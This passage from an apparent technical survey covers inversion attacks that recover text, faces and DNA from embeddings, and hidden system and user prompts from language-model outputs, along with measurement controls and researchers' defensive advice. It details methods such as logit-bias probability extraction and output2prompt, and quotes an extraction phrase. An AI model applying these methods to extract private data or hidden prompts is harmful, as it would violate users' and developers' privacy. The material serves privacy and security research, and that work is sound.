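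They scored each reconstruction by the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of the original abstract. Their model scored 0.87. The published version of vec2text scored 0.70, which rose to 0.77 after further training on the abstracts. Vec2text reached 0.82 when it received a separate embedding for each section of an abstract. The reconstructions were therefore close in meaning to the originals, but the scores do not measure whether doses, dates or patient numbers were correct.

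### Commercial embeddings in 2026

Elaasar and Lopes applied vec2text to two newer commercial models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and to GTR-base for comparison. They trained an inverter and a corrector for each model on 8.8 million web passages. For text-embedding-3-small, training took about 62 hours on five graphics processors.

They tested 800 texts in each of five categories, all between 60 and 80 characters long. The general and health-related instructions are requests that people might type into a chatbot. The paraphrases are versions of the general instructions that a language model had reworded. The table shows the percentage recovered exactly, ignoring capital letters and spaces at the ends:

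| Category | GTR-base | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 47.4% | 31.6% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 24.5% | 18.5% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1% | 19.8% | 12.6% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 14.4% | 9.9% |
| Short pieces of code | 6.0% | 9.8% | 7.0% |

Elaasar and Lopes allowed at most five rounds of correction and followed one guess at a time, while the original experiments used 50 rounds and beam search to reach 92.0% exact matches. Adding beam search alone had raised that figure from 40.6%. More rounds or a wider search might raise the new rates too, so they don't show that embeddings have become safer since 2023.

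Elaasar and Lopes selected the health-related instructions by keywords such as "symptom" and "vaccine", and they are not patients' records. Many may share a stock opening, such as a question about a disease's symptoms, which a decoder can learn from its training data. The experiment had no control in which the decoder received no embedding or the wrong one, so it doesn't show how much of the result came from the embedding and how much from the language model's prior.

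The results also come from one training run per model. With 800 texts, the choice of texts alone could move the 47.4% figure by about 3.5 percentage points either way. This margin is much smaller than the gap between health-related and general instructions, but it doesn't include differences between training runs. Elaasar and Lopes therefore do not claim that text-embedding-3-small is the least private of the three models against every attack.

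They also did not measure how often the decoder recovered names, numbers or other sensitive details. All three models scored above 87 out of 100 on BERTScore for every category of ordinary prose. BERTScore uses a language model to compare the meaning of words in context, and it can be high even when a detail has changed. In one of their illustrations, the original question asked about the early warning signs of type 2 diabetes in adults, and the reconstruction asked about its symptoms and treatment. The wording is wrong, but the reconstruction still reveals that the user asked about diabetes.

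### Attackers with few known pairs

Vec2text needs millions of text-embedding pairs, which an attacker can collect only by querying the embedding model or finding a large leak. Several later attacks need far fewer. *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (TEIA, 2024) uses a small leaked set of pairs to train a substitute for the embedding model, so the attacker never has to query the real one.

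Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, separate learning to write text from learning about the target model. The attacker first trains a decoder on embeddings from a model of their own, using 150,000 sentences of public text. The attacker then takes a few leaked texts with their target embeddings E_V, computes the attacker's own embeddings E_A of the same texts and finds a matrix W for which

E_V W ≈ E_A

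Multiplying a stolen embedding by W converts it into one that the attacker's decoder can read. Finding W is an ordinary least-squares problem with a direct solution, so it requires no training.

Chen and colleagues measured the results with ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 100 and is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. With 1,000 leaked pairs, ALGEN scored about 41 on embeddings from two OpenAI models and 46 on those from T5. Vec2text, trained on the same number of pairs, scored below 20. The attacker's decoder scored only 54 on the attacker's own embeddings, so decoding errors limited the result even where the conversion worked well.

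ALGEN also scored about 10 with a single pair, which Chen and colleagues call a partially successful attack. That score is only slightly higher than the 7 they got from random embeddings. The mathematics also limits what one pair can achieve. If the known text has target embedding v and attacker's embedding a, both written as rows, the smallest matrix that fits is

W = vᵀa / ‖v‖²

A stolen embedding e then becomes eW = (e · v / ‖v‖²) a. This is a multiple of a whatever text produced e, and only the multiplier varies, depending on how similar e is to v. With 30 pairs, the converted embedding is a mixture of 30 known ones, so it can carry more information about the text. ALGEN's score was above 20 with that many pairs.

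Other attacks use no known text-embedding pairs but query the target model during decoding. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) presents ZSinvert, which uses a language model to generate candidate texts, keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the stolen one, and has the language model revise them. It recovers the main meaning of the original text and does not need a new decoder for each embedding model.

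Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero2Text*, build up the text one token at a time:

1. A language model proposes several next tokens for each unfinished sentence.
2. The attacker embeds all the resulting sentences with a local embedding model.
3. The attacker sends only the most promising sentences to the target model and receives their true embeddings.
4. A linear map, fitted to the results so far, estimates the target embeddings of the other sentences.
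5. The attack keeps the sentences that read naturally and have embeddings closest to the stolen one.

The map plays the same role as ALGEN's matrix, except that it converts the attacker's embeddings into the target's, and the attack fits a new one for each stolen embedding. As the map improves, the attack gives more weight to embedding similarity and sends fewer queries per step. Zero2Text has no trained decoder, so it belongs with the optimisation methods.

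On web passages embedded with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, Zero2Text scored 26 on ROUGE-L, compared with 15 for ALGEN and 9 for vec2text. Zero2Text did about as well on medical texts, scoring 25. These scores indicate partial overlap with the original text, far from the exact recovery that vec2text can achieve with enough training data.

Kim and colleagues also limited the rival attacks to 1,000 pairs from a different kind of text. ALGEN scored 15 under this limit, compared with 41 on the same OpenAI model when the leaked pairs and test texts came from one dataset. The comparison is rough because the test texts also differed, but it suggests that a small set of leaked pairs is much more useful when the pairs resemble the texts the attacker wants to read.

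The table shows what each attack requires. An attacker who can query the target model can make the known pairs. Otherwise, the attacker has to find leaked ones.

| Attack | Known pairs | Queries while decoding |
|---|---|---|
| GEIA | Over 100,000 | No |
| Vec2text | Millions | Yes |
| TEIA | Up to 8,000 | No |
| ALGEN | Up to 1,000 | No |
| ZSinvert | None | Yes |
| Zero2Text | None | Yes |

An attacker must know which model produced the embeddings in order to query the right one. Raelijohn and colleagues show that an attacker may be able to identify the model even when its name is kept secret. Their attacker sees only which documents a search system returns, without scores or ranking. The attacker sends the same question to the system and to copies of several candidate models, and rules out every candidate that returns different documents. Random strings of letters, and instructions such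 as a request for a short answer, can help tell the models apart. The method requires a public document collection and a list of candidates that includes the right model.

### From a face template to a picture

In face recognition, the stored embedding of an enrolled person is a *template*. The system accepts a new photograph if

cos(f(x), t) ≥ τ

where f is the recognition model, x the photograph, t the template and τ a threshold set by the operator. Someone with a stolen template can train a decoder on public photographs and their templates, much as Yang and colleagues did with classifier scores. Morris and colleagues cite a 2020 method of this kind, Vec2Face by Duong and colleagues, as evidence that faces can be reconstructed from their embeddings. Its attacker had only black-box access to the recognition model.

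Training for recognition encourages a model to discard information about pose, lighting and expression, because these change between photographs of the same person. The decoder has to fill them in from its prior. If it is trained with squared error, it should tend towards a frontal, evenly lit face, as Yang and colleagues' decoder did when it received only a few scores. However, the attacker may not need the original photograph if the reconstruction passes as the same person.

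The decoder can train directly for that goal by adding a term for identity to its loss, where G is the decoder:

L = (pixel error) + λ · (1 − cos(f(G(t)), t))

The second term decreases as the picture's template gets closer to the stolen one. Computing this term's gradient requires white-box access to f, or a substitute recognition model that behaves like f.

This term can also produce misleading results. A picture may pass because it contains patterns that only f responds to, even if people wouldn't recognise the face. Such a picture might unlock the system the template came from, but passing doesn't show that it reveals what the person looks like. A stronger test compares the reconstruction with a different photograph of the person, using a different recognition model. Smith and colleagues' results for class reconstruction show why the second model matters, since each of their two judging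 classifiers favoured faces from the target model whose training was more like its own.

### Reading DNA from an average

Kreuer and colleagues trained decoders for three models that produce embeddings of DNA: DNABERT-2, Nucleotide Transformer v2 (NTv2) and Evo 2. Each model splits a sequence of the letters A, C, G and T into tokens and computes a hidden state hⱼ for each of its n tokens. The embedding is the average of these states:

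e = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

In these models, a token's state depends partly on its neighbours, so the average of the states can retain information about order. If each letter always had the same state, the average would reflect only how many of each letter there were, and ACGT and TGCA would have the same embedding. Kreuer and colleagues compared all pairs among 2,000 sequences at each length they tested and found no two with identical embeddings, though that is a small sample.

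Their length-conditioned query decoder works in four steps:

1. It converts the embedding into 16 context vectors.
2. It estimates how many tokens the sequence has and adds this information to a "query" for each output position.
3. Six transformer layers combine the queries with one another and with the context vectors.
4. It predicts the tokens at all positions at once and ends the sequence at the first end marker.

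GEIA, by contrast, produces one token at a time. The training loss is the token error plus half the error in the predicted length, so a single decoder can handle sequences of many lengths. The decoders have 21 to 41 million weights, compared with 7 billion for the version of Evo 2 that they invert.

For training and testing, Kreuer and colleagues used short, non-overlapping stretches of the human reference genome, a public sequence assembled from several anonymous donors. The stretches came in 14 lengths, from 10 to 100 nucleotides (DNA letters). For each length, they had between 1 and 4 million sequences and reserved 50,000 of them for testing.

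They scored each reconstruction by the number of letters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn it into the original:

similarity = 1 − (number of changes) / (length of the longer sequence)

If the original is ACGTAC and the reconstruction is ACGTTC, one substitution corrects it, so the similarity is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. Random sequences scored between 0.34 and 0.44 on this measure, depending on length, so a score of 0.5 is not halfway to a perfect reconstruction. The table gives the mean similarity, with the share of exact reconstructions in brackets:

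| Length | NTv2 | Evo 2 | DNABERT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 (88%) | 0.67 (1%) | 0.56 (6%) |
| 25 | 0.98 (71%) | 1.00 (96%) | 0.53 (0.2%) |
| 50 | 0.88 (18%) | 0.93 (32%) | 0.52 (0.1%) |
| 100 | 0.68 (4%) | 0.67 (2%) | 0.51 (0%) |

Reconstruction generally worsened with length, as it did for text. The exception was Evo 2's low score at 10 letters, which Kreuer and colleagues tentatively attribute to how the model processes the edges of very short sequences. The embeddings have enough room for longer sequences, since 100 letters take only 200 bits and NTv2 returns 1,024 numbers. The errors must therefore arise because the averaged states don't preserve enough information or because the decoder can't use all that they preserve. The decoders for NTv2 and Evo 2 were still improving when training ended, so longer training might recover more.

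DNABERT-2's embeddings were much harder to invert. For 100-letter sequences, the decoder put the right letter in the right position 25% of the time, about the same as guessing among four letters. But this depends on which layer the embeddings come from. In a smaller experiment with 25-letter sequences, the similarity was 0.50 for DNABERT-2's last layer and 0.72 for its third. An organisation that released embeddings from an earlier layer would therefore have less protection than the main results suggest.

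People's genomes are nearly identical, so a decoder could score well by reproducing the reference genome and missing the differences that make a person identifiable. Kreuer and colleagues tested for this with sequences from individuals in the public 1000 Genomes Project. Of 15,000 sequences, each 25 letters long, 14,647 matched the reference exactly. Another 338 contained a person's own variants and had not appeared in the decoders' training data. The decoders exactly reconstructed 96.4% of these 338 for Evo 2, 73.4% for NTv2 and none for DNABERT-2, so the Evo 2 and NTv2 embeddings must have contained information about the variants.

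### From short sequences to a person

Kreuer and colleagues then tried to identify people. Their attacker has embeddings of 25-letter stretches of one person's genome, taken from multiple places (*loci*). Each locus has two embeddings because people carry two copies of each chromosome. The attacker decodes the embeddings and compares the decoded sequences with the known genomes of 1,000 people, one of whom is the target, then chooses the person with the highest total similarity over all the loci.

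The table shows the smallest tested number of loci at which the attacker picked the right person at least 99% of the time. A "variable locus" contains a position where at least 5% of chromosome copies in the reference data carry the less common letter.

| Loci and the attacker's knowledge | NTv2 | Evo 2 | DNABERT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable loci, positions known | 32 | 32 | 256 |
| Variable loci, positions unknown | 128 | 64 | Not reached |
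| Random loci, positions known | 512 | 512 | 4,096 |
| Random loci, positions unknown | 2,048 | 2,048 | Not reached |

Thirty-two loci can be enough to pick one person out of 1,000, which takes about 10 bits of information. For a rough calculation, suppose each of a person's two copies of a locus has a 5% chance of carrying the rarer letter. Then 90.25% of people have no copies of that letter, 9.5% have one and 0.25% have two, so learning how many a person has provides 0.48 bits on average. If both letters are equally common, it provides 1.5 bits. Thirty-two independent loci would therefore provide between 15 and 48 bits.

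The totals also explain how the attack could work on DNABERT-2 even though it reconstructed the sequences badly. A reconstruction only slightly closer to the right person's sequence than to other people's helps little at one locus, but these small advantages add up over 256 loci.

The result for 32 loci relies on assumptions that favour the attacker. The attacker has the genomes of all 1,000 candidates and knows that the target is among them and which embeddings belong to the same person. The attacker also knows the reading direction and exact position of every stretch of DNA, and the stretches come from unusually informative places. When the positions were unknown, the attacker searched for each reconstructed sequence in the reference genome. This still worked for NTv2 and Evo 2 but required more loci. Because the scoring rules also changed, the increase does not show how much knowing the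 positions helps.

An attacker who knows the positions could embed the candidates' sequences and look for the closest match to the stolen embeddings, which might make a decoder unnecessary. Kreuer and colleagues mention this approach but did not test it.

A leak of genetic data is also hard to repair, because a person can't change their genome as they could a password. The leak exposes relatives who never agreed to share anything.

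### Misuse and advice

The papers on these attacks report no case of anyone inverting embeddings stolen from a real organisation. Chen and colleagues describe three hypothetical ways an attacker might obtain embeddings: extracting them through an online interface, intercepting an AI agent's traffic with a vector database, or finding a database that an insider has misconfigured. Morris and colleagues used hospital notes with invented names. Kreuer and colleagues used public genomes, and they cite research projects that compute embeddings of short DNA sequences, but no service known to release patients' embeddings.

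The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that misuse has not occurred. An attacker who has copied a database can run ALGEN or GEIA on their own computer, where the data's owner cannot observe it. Even if someone later discovered the theft, they might be unable to tell whether the attacker had decoded anything.

The advice in these papers is the researchers' own and has no official force. Morris and colleagues recommend protecting embeddings as carefully as the text they came from, by technical and perhaps legal means. Elaasar and Lopes advise organisations to control access to stored embeddings and limit how long they keep them, by the same standards they would apply to the original text. An organisation that deletes a customer's messages but keeps their embeddings would not be following that advice.

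Kreuer and colleagues recommend treating the release of DNA embeddings as a disclosure of sensitive genetic information. Before releasing any, an organisation should test how well a decoder can reconstruct the sequences, how much the chosen loci vary between people, and what an attacker could learn about the positions of those loci. No sequence length is reliably safe, because shorter sequences are generally easier to reconstruct and longer ones are more likely to contain identifying variants.

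## Can a decoder recover a hidden prompt?

A language model's outputs are meant only to continue a text, whereas an embedding is meant to summarise it. But the outputs still depend on the whole prompt, which may be unknown to the people who see the outputs. Companies that build apps on language models usually write a *system prompt*, instructions that the app places before each user's message and keeps hidden. A competitor who recovered the system prompt could copy the app. A *user prompt* is what a person types, and someone who sees only the model's reply may want to know what that person asked.

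### Why the probabilities depend on the whole prompt

To choose the next token, a language model takes the last token's hidden state h, a list of D numbers that depends on the whole prompt. It multiplies h by a matrix W with one row for each of the V tokens in its vocabulary. This gives V logits, which softmax converts to probabilities. Llama-2 7B, the open model used in most of these experiments, has D = 4,096 and V = 32,000.

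Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost surely give different last states, so h can in principle identify the prompt. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes an attack that estimates a single hidden state from a device's physical emissions and recovers the prompt from it with a decoder. Most attackers see only what the model computes from h.

In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested how far into a text a single word still affects the next-token probabilities. They replaced a word near the start of each of 100 Wikipedia passages with a synonym, then compared Llama-2's probabilities for the two versions later in the passage. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities can shrink to almost nothing, because it gives most weight to likely tokens. But when they wrote the probabilities as 16-bit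 numbers, some bits still differed far from the replaced word. The probabilities of unlikely tokens hold much of the information about that word, in the same way that AlexNet's small logits held much of the information about its photographs.

One example prompt states that Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa and then asks who painted it. After a correction for how common each token is, the highest-scoring tokens include the start of "Leonardo", but also "Vincent", "Madonna" and "Renaissance". The model would probably never write the last three in its answer, but their raised probabilities suggest that the question is about painting.

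### Decoding one list of probabilities

Morris and colleagues built their decoder from T5-base, the language model also used in vec2text. T5 has one half that reads a sequence and another that writes one, so the 32,000 probabilities must first become a sequence:

1. Take the logarithm of every probability.
2. Cut the list into pieces of 768 numbers, the size of T5's token embeddings. This gives 42 pieces, the last one filled up with zeros.
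3. Pass each piece through its own small network.
4. Let T5 read the 42 results as if they were a sentence of 42 tokens, and write the prompt.

"Language Model Inversion" trained the decoder on pairs of prompts and probability lists. The prompts came from Instructions-2M, a set of 2.33 million instructions assembled for the paper from public collections, with 1% held back for testing. The decoder was trained to maximize the probability of the original prompt's tokens, the same objective GEIA uses for sentence embeddings. Sequences were limited to 64 tokens.

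The decoder recovered 26.6% of the test prompts exactly from the base version of Llama-2 7B and 23.4% from the chat version, which was trained further to follow instructions. The token F1 scores were 78% and 76%, respectively. For the chat version, exact recovery fell on less familiar kinds of prompts, to 8.2% for coding requests and 6.6% for a set of conversational prompts collected by Anthropic.

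A larger decoder can improve on these rates. In a smaller experiment, increasing the decoder from 60 million to 738 million weights raised the BLEU score from 38.5 to 47.8. The size of the target model made almost no difference, as scores were between 38.4 and 39.4 for four versions of GPT-2 with 117 million to 1.6 billion weights. Repeated correction, which accounts for most of vec2text's accuracy on embeddings, did not help here. The score was 58.7 after one correction and 56.4 after five.

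Morris and colleagues also trained decoders on only the k highest probabilities:

| Probabilities kept | BLEU |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 8.0 |
| 1,000 | 21.4 |
| 10,000 | 30.7 |
| 32,000 | 38.5 |

The 1,000 most likely tokens account for 98% of the total probability on average, yet keeping only their probabilities reduced the score by almost half. Yang and colleagues' decoder could reconstruct a recognisable face from 10 of 530 scores, but ten next-token probabilities are nearly useless for recovering a prompt.

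### Recovering probabilities that an interface hides

An interface that reports only the model's chosen token can still reveal all the probabilities if it lets users set a *logit bias*, a number that the service adds to the logit of any token the user specifies. Users normally set one to encourage or ban certain words. Morris and colleagues use it to measure how far each token's logit is below that of the most likely token.

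Suppose the most likely token has a logit of 10 and another token has a logit of 4. The attacker sets the temperature to zero, so the model always returns the token with the highest logit. With a bias of 5 on the second token, the model still returns the first, and with a bias of 7 it returns the second. The attacker repeatedly halves the interval between 5 and 7 and finds that the change occurs at 6. The second token's probability is therefore e⁻⁶, or about 0.25%, of the first token's. After doing this for every token, the attacker can compute all the probabilities, because they must add up to 1.

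The number of queries is the vocabulary size multiplied by the number of halvings. For 32,000 tokens and ten halvings, that is 320,000 queries for a single prompt.

If the interface also reports the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, about one query per token is enough. Let p be the top token's probability before the attacker adds a bias b to token i, and p′ its probability afterwards. The definition of softmax gives:

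pᵢ = (p / p′ − 1) / (e^b − 1)

For example, suppose adding a bias of 6.91 to token i lowers the top token's probability from 0.6 to 0.3. Since e^6.91 − 1 is about 1,000, token i's original probability was about (0.6 / 0.3 − 1) / 1,000, or 0.1%.

### Working from text alone

Many services return only text. Morris and colleagues trained a decoder on one reply per prompt from the chat model. It recovered no test prompt exactly, although its token F1 was 65%. A reply shows which token the model picked at each step, but not the probabilities of the others.

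*Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2024) instead introduces output2prompt, a method that gives the decoder 64 replies to the same prompt, sampled at a high temperature so that they differ. It again uses T5-base, but the reading half processes each reply separately before the writing half receives them all. With 64 replies of 64 tokens, separate processing requires 64 times fewer comparisons between tokens than processing all the replies together. Training used 30,000 prompts and took four hours on one graphics processor.

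Output2prompt recovered 21.1% of the chat model's prompts exactly, close to the 23.4% that Morris and colleagues recovered from a full list of probabilities. For the base model it recovered 41.0%, well above their 26.6%. Increasing the number of replies from 64 to 256 raised the BLEU score only slightly, from 56.8 to 57.7. Lowering the temperature from 1.5 to 1 reduced the score to 45.0.

A decoder that takes text as input can also take replies from models it was not trained on. When Zhang and colleagues applied the decoder trained on Llama-2 Chat to replies from GPT-3.5, it recovered 9.0% of prompts exactly.

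The number of replies this attack needs limits who could use it. Anyone can collect 64 replies that depend on an app's system prompt by sending the app 64 questions, but an outsider will rarely have 64 replies to a single prompt that another user typed.

### Compressing the probabilities without loss

*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) returns to probabilities but uses those from many steps of the reply. Its method, PILS, is practical because the probabilities contain far fewer independent numbers than there are tokens in the vocabulary.

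Suppose a model's hidden state is a single number, h, and its three tokens have weights 2, 1 and 0, so the logits are 2h, h and 0. If h = 1, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The natural logarithm of the ratio of the second probability to the third is h, so the first probability adds no information.

In a real model, let wᵢ be the row of W for token i. Subtracting the log-probability of a reference token r removes the constant that softmax introduces:

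log pᵢ − log p_r = (wᵢ − w_r) · h

Each such difference is one linear equation in the D unknown numbers of h. With D suitable tokens, the differences determine h, and h determines all V probabilities. For Llama-2 7B, 4,096 numbers can therefore replace 32,000 with no loss apart from rounding. Attackers usually don't know W, so they get h multiplied by an unknown matrix. But the matrix is the same for every prompt, so the decoder can learn to work with it. Nazir and colleagues use 100 more tokens than necessary, chosen at random, because some tokens' rows in W are nearly redundant.

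This also helps explain the earlier table, where the decoder did worse with 10,000 probabilities than with all of them. Ten thousand are more than enough to determine the hidden state of any model that Morris and colleagues tested, so the rest were redundant in principle, but they still added information the decoder could use.

Compression also saves queries. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, which has a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens and an estimated hidden size of about 4,600, an attacker can invert 21 steps with fewer queries than one complete list requires.

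PILS recovers the hidden states of the last prompt token and the reply tokens, up to the unknown matrix. SipIt and the search by Słowikowski and Majewski require the states of the earlier prompt tokens, which PILS doesn't recover. PILS therefore trains a T5-base decoder to reconstruct the prompt from the sequence of compressed states.

With one step, the decoder recovered 24.3% of the chat model's prompts. This is about the same as Morris and colleagues' method, as expected if compression loses no information. A decoder trained on 32 steps and given 64 recovered 51.1%. For coding requests it recovered 60.5%, compared with 16.9% for output2prompt.

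The next table shows exact recovery by decoders trained on 16 steps, first when they received 16 steps and then when they received 32:

| Target model | Prompts like the training data | Coding requests | Anthropic's prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 40.5% → 45.4% | 23.4% → 56.7% | 6.6% → 9.9% |
| Llama 2 | 44.7% → 51.2% | 34.6% → 48.1% | 27.8% → 35.4% |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 30.2% → 32.6% | 12.1% → 21.6% | 4.9% → 5.1% |

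Nazir and colleagues summarise the gain as 5 to 27 percentage points, but these figures range from 0.2 to 33.3. They suggest that the decoder can use longer inputs because T5 had already learned to process long sequences and represents the distance between tokens rather than their absolute positions.

PILS transfers less well to other models than output2prompt does. Models from different families have different vocabularies but share many tokens (24,184 for Llama 2 and Mistral). Nazir and colleagues take the target model's log-probabilities for the shared tokens, use least squares to find the Llama 2 hidden state that would best reproduce them, and give the corresponding compressed probabilities to the existing decoder. On replies from Mistral 7B, this reached a token F1 of 38%, compared with 61% for output2prompt. Nazir and colleagues suggest that the PILS decoder learns details specific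 to one model, whereas a decoder that reads text has to rely on more general clues.

### How much of the prompt does the reply repeat?

Models often repeat part of a question in their answer, so a decoder could succeed by copying. Nazir and colleagues followed individual prompts as they gave the decoder more steps. Some words of the prompt became recoverable just after the model wrote them. Others became recoverable after the model wrote a related word, such as "afraid" after "fear", or a word with no obvious connection, such as "felt" after "have".

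Repetition cannot explain the 24.3% of prompts recovered from a single step, because the model has not yet written anything. Much of the rise to 51.1% could come from repetition, but Nazir and colleagues do not measure how much. One way to measure this would be to compare recovery from replies that share words with the prompt and from replies that don't.

Base models repeat their prompts most readily, so an attacker may not need a decoder for them. In Morris and colleagues' tests, the best of 20 instructions such as "Please tell me your prompt!" got base Llama-2 7B to repeat 61.5% of coding requests exactly, more than PILS recovered from the same model. None of the 20 recovered any prompt exactly from the chat version.

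### User prompts seen through one reply

In *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025) reconstruct a user's prompt from a single reply. The target model itself writes the reconstruction. They keep its weights fixed and train only an encoder, which converts the reply into vectors that the model reads in place of a prompt. They first train the encoder to produce similar representations for different replies to the same prompt, then train it on pairs of replies and prompts. The attacker needs the model's weights, so the method applies only to open models.

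Across eight collections of instructions, the method recovered 10.4% of prompts exactly from one reply, with a BLEU score of 41.8. Output2prompt, retrained on the same data, recovered 4.0% and scored 35.3. The method needed only 20% to 30% of the training data to match output2prompt.

Ye and colleagues attribute this to an "invariant latent space", meaning that a model that maps prompts to replies already contains much of the reverse mapping. Their ablation gives only modest support for this, because the BLEU score fell from 35.2 to 33.4 when they replaced the target model with Qwen2, a different language model. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having any large language model write the prompt, rather than from reusing the target.

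Their main example of an attacker is also questionable. In it, several computers each run some of a model's layers, and the last one has access to the reply but not the prompt. But that computer also receives hidden states from the one before it. If it receives them for every prompt token and has the earlier layers' weights, it could use SipIt to recover the prompt exactly.

In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) don't need the target model's weights or probabilities. They train a language model from scratch to write backwards, predicting each token from the ones after it. For training data, they have the target model continue from every token in its vocabulary, then reverse the results. They finish training on 400 real prompts and their replies. Given a reversed reply, the decoder keeps writing until it produces a prompt. Sampling repeatedly gives several candidate prompts, as with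 Nash and colleagues' density decoders.

On 100 test prompts to a small model, Qwen3-0.6B Chat, this decoder scored 63.1 on BLEU, compared with 40.6 for the best version of output2prompt. It was slightly behind on ROUGE-L, with 67.0 against 69.9. Suhail and colleagues also report an "exact match" of 64.8%, which can't be the share of prompts recovered in full. If it were, the average token F1 would be at least 64.8%, because each of those prompts would score 100%, but they report an average of 63.6%.

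The scores probably vary widely between prompts. If the margin of 4.6 reported for BLEU is a standard error over 100 prompts, the standard deviation is 46, which is possible only if most scores are near 0 or 100. The decoder would then reproduce some prompts almost perfectly and recover almost nothing of others. On replies from Llama-2 7B Chat, which has a different vocabulary, the average score fell to 17.

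### System prompts seen through many replies

To recover a system prompt, Zhang and colleagues send the app four requests, each for a list of 16 items, such as sentences describing the app or questions it can answer. The decoder takes the resulting 64 items as input. The app's owner would find it hard to block these requests because they look like those of any curious user.

No large collection of real system prompts was available, so GPT-3.5 wrote 26,000 synthetic ones from the names and descriptions of apps in OpenAI's GPT Store. Output2prompt had a BLEU score of 36.8 and a token F1 of 74% on 1,000 of these, but only 6.4 and 38% on 29 real prompts from the store. The synthetic prompts all came from one model following one set of instructions, which makes them easier to guess.

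Probabilities help here too, but not enough to recover prompts accurately. PILS, trained on ordinary instructions, scored 10.8 BLEU on real store prompts given to Llama 2 Chat. Further training on 50 examples raised the score to 16.4. Nazir and colleagues think a better collection of real system prompts would help considerably.

Ye and colleagues tested their method on synthetic system prompts, with eight replies per prompt. It recovered 2 of 500 prompts exactly (0.4%). GPT-4o judged 94.2% of the recovered prompts similar to the originals, compared with 79.2% for output2prompt.

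A competitor who wants to copy an app may need only the meaning of its prompt, not the exact wording. On the real store prompts, GPT-4o classified 65.5% of output2prompt's versions as likely to produce similar replies. GPT-4o compared only the text of the prompts, so a stronger test would run both prompts on new questions and compare the replies.

Some instructions do not affect ordinary replies. Zhang and colleagues describe a prompt that makes the model act as a historian until the user types "CHANGE", and as a futurist afterwards. An attacker who never types that word would recover only the historian instruction. They also warn that examples included in a prompt may not be recovered exactly.

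### Length, names and numbers

Output2prompt writes about 200 tokens regardless of the original's length, because its training prompts were about that long. For synthetic system prompts averaging 433 tokens, it wrote 204 on average. BLEU fell to 14.0, from 36.7 for prompts of the usual length, but the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two texts hardly changed (0.974 against 0.978). Cosine similarity therefore barely reflects the loss of more than half the text. It is also high for poor reconstructions. In Morris and colleagues' tests, a baseline with a BLEU score of 3 and no exact matches still had a cosine similarity of 0.75.

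Details that identify people are the hardest to recover. Morris and colleagues inserted names, dates and places from biographies into instructions and counted how often their one-step decoder reproduced them. It recovered 76% to 87% of countries, depending on the target model and the source of the biographies, but only 7% to 18% of days and months, 3% to 6% of first names and 1% to 2% of last names.

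The difference probably reflects how much each detail affects the next token. A model can't name the capital of Uzbekistan without using the country, but the answer to a math problem about buying bread is the same whoever buys it. In one such problem, the decoder replaced a shopper named Qahtani with Sally, and the bread with candy and chips.

The decoder's prior can make such errors look convincing. One prompt mentioned John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men*, published in 1937. The reconstruction named J.D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye* and correctly gave its publication year as 1951. The prompt didn't contain that year, so it must have come from T5's training.

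Vec2text, by contrast, recovered most of the full names from embeddings of hospital notes. The results are not directly comparable because the texts and target models differed. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that names are much easier to recover from a stored embedding than from a single list of next-token probabilities.

### What interfaces expose

The possible attacks depend on what the service returns. In 2023, Morris and colleagues described a service that returned either sampled text or the five highest log-probabilities. In 2025, Nazir and colleagues reported that OpenAI's interface offered a logit bias, an option to always pick the most likely token, and that token's log-probability, which together are enough for PILS. They noted that some services had deprecated the logit bias but that it had not disappeared. Providers can change these options at any time, so whether a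 particular service is open to PILS depends on the options it currently documents.

Even where such options exist, the person who wants the prompt may not have access to them. A developer who calls a model directly can set a logit bias, but usually wrote the system prompt and has no need to recover it. Users of the finished app normally see only text, which is enough for output2prompt but not for PILS. PILS is therefore a threat mainly when the provider adds a hidden prompt of its own, or when an app lets its users set the model's options.

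## How is leakage measured, and what reduces it?

A decoder trained on faces produces a face even when it receives random numbers instead of the target model's output. To measure how much an output reveals, researchers have to compare the decoder's reconstructions with what it could have produced without that output.

### Controls for the prior

One control gives a trained decoder the wrong output, such as the scores for a different photograph. If the reconstructions match the originals as well as before, they came from the decoder's prior. But a wrong output can make reconstructions worse than the prior alone would, for example by causing the decoder to add a beard, so this control may overstate how much the right output contributes.

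A fairer control is a second decoder trained on shuffled pairs, in which each input comes with the output for some other input. These outputs carry no information about the inputs they are paired with, so the decoder can learn only the prior. If the ordinary decoder recovers 60% of the words in a set of messages and the shuffled one recovers 35%, the outputs account for the other 25 percentage points.

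Squared error has a simpler control. Without the model's output, the best guess is the average input, and its error equals the variance of the inputs. In the data-poisoning study by Zhou and colleagues, the decoder reconstructed FaceScrub faces with an error of 0.2076, which rose to 0.2318 under their defence. They do not report the error of the average face, so it is unclear how much the decoder recovered in either case. If that error were 0.24, even the undefended decoder would have recovered little beyond an average face, whereas at 0.5 the defended one would still have recovered a good deal.

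An attacker can also skip the decoder, find the auxiliary example whose output is closest to the stolen one, and return that example's input. Nash and colleagues made a similar comparison with their classifiers' training images. A decoder that does no better than this lookup has not learned to reconstruct anything new, although the lookup may expose a person whose photograph is in the auxiliary data.

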